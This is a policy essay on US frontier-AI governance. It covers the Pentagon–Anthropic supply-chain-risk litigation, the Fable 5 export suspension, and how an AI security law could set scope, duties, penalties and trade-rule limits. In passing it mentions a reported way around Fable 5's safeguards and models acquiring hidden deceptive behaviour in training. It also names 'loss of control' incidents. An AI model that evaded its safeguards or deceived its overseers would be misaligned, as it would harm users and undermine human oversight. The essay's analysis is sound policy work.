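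Governments can also combine these powers. In June 2025 the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel only after Nippon agreed to a "golden share", which gives the President a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. The government had no general right to that veto, but got it because it could block the purchase. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies. Such stakes would create the same conflict of interest as the government's stake in Intel.

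### What the Pentagon demanded

The Pentagon and Anthropic agree on most facts of their dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all such limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude couldn't yet operate lethal weapons reliably, and that surveillance law didn't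 account for what AI can do with Americans' data.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. As Lin noted, the two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

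Nobody has tested the second threat in court. The act's regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. Anthropic could have used both arguments. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract. That answer is somewhat persuasive, because Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits in the defence contract. But it would fail if the Pentagon needed Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop it refusing certain tasks, since a retrained model would be a new product.

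Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Two formal letters dated 3 March arrived on 4 March, each based on a different procurement law, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

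The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also objected to the company's demand for an "approval role" in operations and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an email about a new contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

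### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had sent challenges under the two procurement laws to different places.

Anthropic mostly won in California. In an early ruling on 26 March, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that no domestic company had ever been labelled a supply chain risk. In August Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company didn't meet the definition in section 3252, the law at issue, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law also requires the Secretary to find that no milder measure would work, and the Pentagon's records didn't show that it had considered any. Section 3252 didn't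 allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Section 4713, the law at issue, has a wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's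 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The judges also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon is running it, which addresses Michael's fear of sabotage during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, was concerned with what Anthropic builds in before delivery, since the company admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it would have a chance to find such refusals. But every developer trains its models to refuse something, so on Katsas's reasoning a future administration could exclude almost any developer.

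Supporters of the Pentagon think it needs that freedom. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. On the other side, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they included Avril Haines and Susan Rice.

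The Pentagon could stop buying Claude without any designation, as Lin stressed. The designation also gave it power over other companies' choices, because contractors must keep Claude out of their defence work. The appeals court's ruling leaves that restriction in place, while Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic against the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

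### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order that covered only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. It cut off Americans too because it couldn't tell the two groups apart. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic received it on 12 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

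The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

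Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and no tester had found a way to defeat Fable 5's safeguards across the board. It argued that no developer could release a new model under the government's standard. The government hasn't published its technical evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger was serious. But officials approved the return of the same model within three weeks, which suggests they came to see the risk as manageable.

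The settlement gave the government a say over Anthropic's future releases as well as a repaired safeguard. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, and to work with officials on how it releases current and future models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if the company falls short of these commitments. Trump's executive order, signed ten days before the suspension, had kept early access voluntary, but the government gained its say through an export-control letter. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers that June, after a government request.

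### Who decides who gets access

RUSI calls this process securitisation, in which officials present an issue as an urgent threat and then settle it in a small group, outside ordinary politics. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves security attention, but objects that a few people in Washington and Silicon Valley now decide who may use the best models, on terms nobody else can see. It also objects that other countries and the public have no say. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit during the suspension, but they didn't discuss the directive.

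RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU AI Act, under which the AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under published legal powers. The American threshold for early access is classified. Without a shared standard, each developer negotiates alone, and a company that has just been labeled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. Developers also have a commercial reason to agree, since trusted-partner status helps them win government contracts.

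According to the commentary, shut-out countries will turn to their own models or to Chinese open-weight ones. That is plausible. Alibaba's Qwen was already the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, but it became popular before the suspension, and cost may explain much of its popularity.

AI companies can also deny people access to their models. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast said that private companies shouldn't decide alone who gets models that can find security flaws, because they might leave out operators of critical infrastructure. RUSI proposes that governments and developers agree now on what triggers a review and what a "trusted" user must do, publish those criteria, and set formal standards later. Officials could keep the technical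 details of a threat secret and still publish who decides, how long a restriction lasts and how to appeal.

### The argument over a federal backstop

Developers could also gain power, including through access to public money. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop", meaning a loan guarantee, would make it cheaper to finance AI chips. She soon wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. By then OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its annualised revenue was about $20 billion.

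Altman did support public help for American chip factories, and in October 2025 OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend the tax credit for those factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. A tax credit leaves lenders with the risk that the company fails, while a guarantee moves that risk to taxpayers. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on a developer's $100 billion loan from 8 percent to 5 percent, the developer would save $3 billion a year. The government would owe up to $100 billion if the developer couldn't repay. Federal budget law limits such guarantees by requiring Congress to fund the expected loss in advance. If officials expected to lose a tenth of the money, Congress would have to provide $10 billion.

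David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying the country had at least five major frontier developers and others would replace one that failed. His argument also weakens the case for designation, since a developer that is easy to replace is hardly critical. A company seeking infrastructure status would have to argue that it is hard to replace, and lenders might take that status as a sign that the government would rescue it. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that the expectation of rescue had been worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks. But MetLife sued to escape its designation as systemically important, so it evidently thought the duties outweighed any such benefit.

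### Small and open-weight developers

Companies can also gain when the state excludes a rival. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

Ordinary compliance rules can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose audits, security staff and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend 25 percent. Privacy law provides some evidence of this effect. In the week after the EU's data-protection regulation took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors, and the suppliers' market became 17 percent more concentrated, according to the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. Their figures describe the short run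 and a different industry. Slow procedures also favour large companies, since few start-ups could wait 18 months for a security clearance.

Legislators can use a threshold to spare small developers the heaviest duties. California's SB 53 reserves those duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A threshold doesn't solve the problem for open-weight developers, because they can't meet some duties at any size. They can't monitor users who run the model on their own computers, close an abuser's account or recall a copy. A law that required those things would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold. Some people would welcome the ban, since nobody can repair a dangerous model after its release. But it would also remove the protection these models give against a cut-off like the one in June. Both closed developers and officials who want to control access therefore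 have a reason to prefer a market with only a few closed developers.

### Duties as the price of support

Supporters of infrastructure status can reply that the state should attach conditions to its support. Banks accept supervision along with deposit insurance. Since 1996, American grid owners have had to carry rivals' electricity on the same terms as their own. Companies that took CHIPS Act subsidies agreed not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. An AI developer that wanted a guarantee or a faster grid connection could likewise be required to publish its prices, reserve computing time for small companies and researchers, and keep serving hospitals if it went bankrupt.

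Such bargains can also entrench the companies that make them. In 1913 AT&T settled an antitrust dispute with the US government by letting independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines, and it dominated American telephony until the government broke it up in 1984. A company's duties can lapse while its advantages remain, as when Intel gave the government shares and the government dropped conditions tied to building factories.

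Fair-access rules could also require AI developers to permit any lawful use of their models, just as a phone company must carry any lawful call. The Pentagon demanded this of Anthropic. Such a rule would also stop developers from refusing customers whose requests are legal but dangerous. A narrower rule could forbid developers to favour some customers over others, while letting them set limits on use that they publish in advance and apply to everyone, including the government.

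## How could such a law be written?

No single test for which companies a law covers suits every risk. A test based on a company's size fits the dangers of developing frontier models, and one based on how much others depend on the company fits outages, but neither covers a supplier of quantum equipment. Congress had several frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026 but had passed none, so most drafting choices were still open.

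### What should the law cover?

The widest option is to cover a whole sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to have CISA audit AI data centres and develop enforceable security standards for the entire chain, from chips to the platforms that deliver models. The argument for covering the whole chain is that attackers look for whichever part the law leaves out. One objection is that broadly defined sectors lead to broad laws. The Mercatus Center notes that, by CISA's own figures, three of the 16 existing sectors account for more than half of the American economy. In 2023 Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill aimed only at AI that directly manages critical infrastructure, but Mercatus found that it could still cover a driverless Lyft car or the software that cools a data centre. The senators had announced a revived version by September 2026, according to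 WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Physical assets are easier to define, because an inspector can measure a building's power supply. But a law limited to physical assets would protect the building without covering the developer that rents space in it.

Legislators could instead define the law's scope by function, covering anything essential services can't work without, whoever owns it. This approach is best suited to dealing with outages, but officials would need to know which hospitals and banks rely on which supplier, and no American agency collects that information.

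A short list of named companies gives the most certainty. Mercatus favours one, with criteria fixed by Congress, because a list that CISA controlled could keep growing. But any company on the list could sue, as MetLife did, and the list may be out of date within a year.

### Companies, models or uses

Much of the American debate has been about whether to regulate AI models or the ways people use them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue instead for regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models.

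A law that uses a computing threshold to decide which AI models it covers can miss capable ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came largely from new training methods and from spending longer on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

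Even counting the calculations is difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computing used to produce artificial training data, the computing used in failed training runs, and any learning after release. States could decide these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or hundreds of small models might together do something that none could do alone. A legal trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would have a worse flaw, because it would reward developers for not looking for those abilities.

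Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest covering any company that spent more than an illustrative threshold of $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking, where a failure inside the company can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines can sensibly be regulated one by one because they rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory. The Hugging Face attack supports their argument, since it came from an unreleased research model and weak security around it.

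People who prefer rules on models can answer that a model able to help make a weapon is dangerous no matter who built it, and that such rules don't restrict its users. Those who prefer rules on uses want developers to be free to experiment, and can add that a hospital regulator understands hospitals better than an AI agency would.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users can't detect deceptive behaviour that a model acquired in training. They also think rules on uses apply too broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs, loans and services. They suggest that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. By their own account the bill exempted small businesses, but the concern still applies to larger employers.

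Their own evidence raises the hardest objection. If o1-mini shows that capable models are getting cheaper, a company spending $50 million may one day build a dangerous one, and a $1 billion threshold will miss it. They concede this and admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They still expect the biggest developers to pose distinct risks that need their own rules. That is a persuasive reason to supervise those developers, but dangerous biological knowledge would need a separate rule that applies to companies of any size.

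### Triggers and how they age

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July, sets thresholds for both models and companies. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later rounds of training. Heavier duties begin when the developer and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. The heaviest begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding these thresholds by splitting its budget among subsidiaries.

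These tests have gaps. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, because they apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending tests. Officials would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the threshold.

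A threshold based on a number of calculations goes out of date fastest. As computing gets cheaper, it covers more ordinary models, and it misses efficient ones. A threshold based on dollars spent on computing partly adjusts for falling prices. If prices halve every two years, $100 million will buy four times as many calculations in four years, so a model will need four times as many to reach the threshold. Company revenue and spending change more slowly, and auditors already check them.

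The number of dependent services stays relevant for longer, but the data behind it can be out of date within months as customers switch suppliers. This measure also identifies developers only after others rely on them. The EU AI Act uses a rough version of it, letting the Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

An official's judgement need never go out of date, but companies can't predict it. The classified tests in Trump's June order have this drawback. A sensible compromise is to presume that the law covers any company that meets a published numerical threshold, but let officials add or exempt companies with written reasons that a court can review.

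### Four firms under three scopes

Suppose Congress is choosing among three versions of the law. The sector version uses Americans for Responsible Innovation's definition of AI. The company version covers anyone spending more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The function version covers any supplier whose loss would stop important work within a day at 100 or more hospitals, banks, utilities or public agencies.

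Four firms are waiting to hear whether they are in scope:

- **A frontier developer** spends $4 billion a year on research and rents all its data centres. Its model drafts discharge notes for 320 hospitals, and 120 of them also use it to monitor their networks, with no tested replacement.
- **A cloud company** rents computers to that developer and stores the records of 200 hospitals. It trains no models.
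- **A small open-weight developer** has $40 million in revenue. Thirty hospitals run its model on their own servers.
- **A maker of quantum refrigerators** supplies most of Europe's quantum laboratories.

| Firm | Sector version | Company version | Function version | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Caught | Caught | Caught, because of the 120 hospitals | Only the function version shows officials which hospitals to warn before a shutdown |
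| Cloud company | Caught for its AI data centres | Missed | Caught | Under the company version, it need not prepare for an outage that would stop the developer's service |
| Small open-weight developer | Caught | Missed | Missed, since hospitals can keep running their copies | Either it bears duties written for giants, or nobody has to test its model |
| Refrigerator maker | Missed | Missed | Missed | It needs a supply-chain or investment-screening law |

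Combining the company and function versions would cover the two firms whose failure would do the most damage. The largest real cloud companies also build models, so the company version alone would cover some of them, but only as developers. The law would have to state that it also covers their hosting business.

The open-weight developer is the hardest case. Because the developer can't recall a model after publishing it, a short test for weapons-related abilities before publication would address the main danger. The government could pay for the test so that a company with $40 million in revenue didn't have to.

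### Matching duties to the risk

A security baseline can require a result, such as preventing any single employee from copying a model's weights, or a method, such as having two people approve access. Required results stay relevant longer than required methods but are harder to inspect. Congress could put the result in the statute and leave methods to an agency. The FRONTIER Act does part of this by requiring large developers to publish how they protect their weights and giving the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for those plans.

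Incident reporting depends on clear definitions. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report theft of weights and "loss of control" of a model whether or not anyone is hurt, unlike California's law. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted, but the bill doesn't define loss of control. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report under it. A few worked examples in the statute would help show which incidents count.

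The FRONTIER Act does not cover continuity. Its nine sections, summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), deal mainly with catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply and still leave 120 hospitals without network monitoring. A continuity duty should bind the developer as well as the hospitals that keep a standby. The law could require the developer to give notice before withdrawing a model, except in an emergency. Regulators could also turn the hospitals' switching drills into stress tests, without telling the developer in advance which failure they will simulate.

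Mapping its suppliers is the only duty that would make sense for the refrigerator maker. To limit paperwork, the law could cover only parts that would take more than six months to replace, and it should keep the information confidential.

A law requiring independent audits would need to specify what auditors judge. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly check that each large developer follows its own plan, which is the kind of audit Khan considers too narrow. It would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Officials would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems.

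The standard itself is less convincing, because a verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and no engineering test can settle that. Companies could also hide problems by redacting their reports. Khan suggests that they file a complete, confidential version with the regulator, so that someone can check what they removed.

### Agency, budget, penalties and liability

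The bills differ on who should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department, while the AI Kill Switch Act would put Homeland Security in charge. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

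Splitting the work is reasonable, but one official needs the final word when hospitals rely on a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline, since officials could cite export grounds instead.

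The budget can matter more than the choice of agency. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer could release its model if the government ran out of time, so Congress could weaken the law by underfunding the reviewers. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA on 12 November, but the federal centre that tests models gets $10 million. Congress could charge developers, as it does with nuclear operators, whose fees cover most of the NRC's budget. Five developers paying $20 million each would give the centre ten times what it has now. To keep the centre independent, Congress should set the fee and make it payable whatever the reviewers conclude.

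For penalties, the main choice is between a fixed sum and a share of revenue. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is more than three times the annual revenue of a $100 million company but less than 1 percent of the revenue of a $40 billion one. A share of revenue adjusts for size, but it would be tiny for a start-up that spends billions before it has any sales. European laws often set both and apply whichever is higher.

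Liability decides who pays when a covered company follows the rules and someone is harmed anyway. Companies would welcome a law that made compliance a complete defence, but they would have little reason to do more than it required, while a law that gave compliance no weight would give careful companies no credit. As a middle course, courts could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree in separate papers about whether regulation should replace ordinary liability or build on it. Khan thinks liability is what would give the other duties consequences, and criticises OpenAI's blueprint for offering only a general principle.

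### Expiry dates and leaving the list

Expiry dates force legislators to review rules written for earlier technology, but they also let duties lapse through neglect, as happened in 2023 to the power to regulate security at chemical plants. Drafters can reduce that risk by choosing carefully what expires. In the FRONTIER Act, a preliminary emergency order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. In the wider package from which the bill came, the ban on certain state AI laws would last three years unless Congress renewed it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress did nothing, power would return to the states rather than lapse altogether.

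The law also needs a way to remove companies from the list. The FRONTIER Act would do this automatically by recalculating revenue and spending each month, based on the previous 36 months. This is simple, but a declining developer could lose its duty to protect its model weights while it still held them. Legislators could keep that duty in force until the company deletes the weights or transfers them to another covered firm.

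Under the function version, if enough of the 120 hospitals proved in a drill that they could switch models within a day, the developer would fall below the threshold and could be removed from the law's coverage. This would give the developer a commercial reason to help its customers prepare to switch.

### One statute or several?

One law for AI, chips and quantum technologies would let the same officials map all three supply chains. These chains overlap because quantum control equipment contains programmable chips and AI developers compete for the same advanced chips. A single law would also prevent conflicting definitions.

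American experience suggests that such a law would be hard to pass. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, ran to 269 pages on AI alone. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its parts as frontier AI, workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. As many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so it was split into 11 bills. Even so, Saxena reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

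Legislators put other measures into whichever bill was available. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that includes provisions to protect electricity customers from data-centre costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. An export limit can be added to another bill because it works on its own, whereas duties on developers need a new office, auditors and fees.

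The EU is already writing separate laws for chips, cloud computing and quantum technologies, and a proposed investment fund would serve several of them. Separate laws are the better model because the technologies need different timetables. Computing thresholds for AI may need revising every two years, while a chip factory takes longer than that to build. A short common law could cover supplier mapping, confidentiality and foreign takeovers, and it would also be the most useful law for the refrigerator maker.

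### What trade rules allow

A government that wants to favour domestic suppliers has to consider its trade agreements. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement requires its members to open many public contracts to one another's companies. The United States, Japan and the EU belong to it, but China doesn't.

The procurement agreement may make the proposed Quantum Act much less restrictive than its preference for EU-controlled companies suggests. Global Times' *EU reportedly shuts China out of quantum procurement*, citing Reuters' account of the draft, reports that companies from the agreement's members could also bid. UA.News' *EU plans to exclude Chinese firms from quantum procurement* reports that American companies could take part, although the EU could still restrict particular purchases on security grounds. If these accounts are right, the Basque government could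 probably still have bought its IBM machine, and the rule would mainly exclude Chinese companies. Officials said they could also exclude Chinese-controlled firms in Hong Kong, which is a separate member of the agreement.

Paying for a factory is usually safer under trade law than paying companies to buy its products, because WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on using domestic goods instead of imports. Governments have more freedom in their own purchasing, within limits. In 2013 WTO judges ruled against a Canadian scheme in which Ontario paid high prices for renewable electricity if producers used enough local equipment. They rejected the argument that this was government purchasing, because Ontario was buying electricity but discriminating against foreign equipment. A ministry that bought a cloud service only if its servers contained European chips might face the same objection.

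Governments can invoke national security to justify trade restrictions, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that WTO panels can review such claims. Enforcement is weak because the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can stall a case by appealing. Retaliation is therefore the more practical limit on these restrictions. In June 2025 the EU barred Chinese companies from large public contracts for medical devices because China restricted European devices, and China responded with similar limits within weeks.

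Reciprocity, under which a country opens its contracts only to companies from countries that do the same, gives others a reason to open their markets. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU has asked for reciprocity and non-discrimination in the Quantum Act and warned that exclusion would raise the cost of innovation. The chamber represents companies that want the contracts, and China has not joined the procurement agreement that would give them a right to bid. But the warning about cost applies to European firms too. According to the Commission, the EU has 32 percent of the world's quantum companies but only 6 percent of the patents, so many of these companies probably need foreign technology. The refrigerator maker would gain little from a protected home market if its customers in America and Asia had to buy from domestic suppliers.

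Legislators could avoid some of these disputes by replacing ownership rules with a test that any supplier can pass, such as the suggested requirement that cloud providers be able to operate for a year without help from abroad. The test would apply to European and American companies alike.
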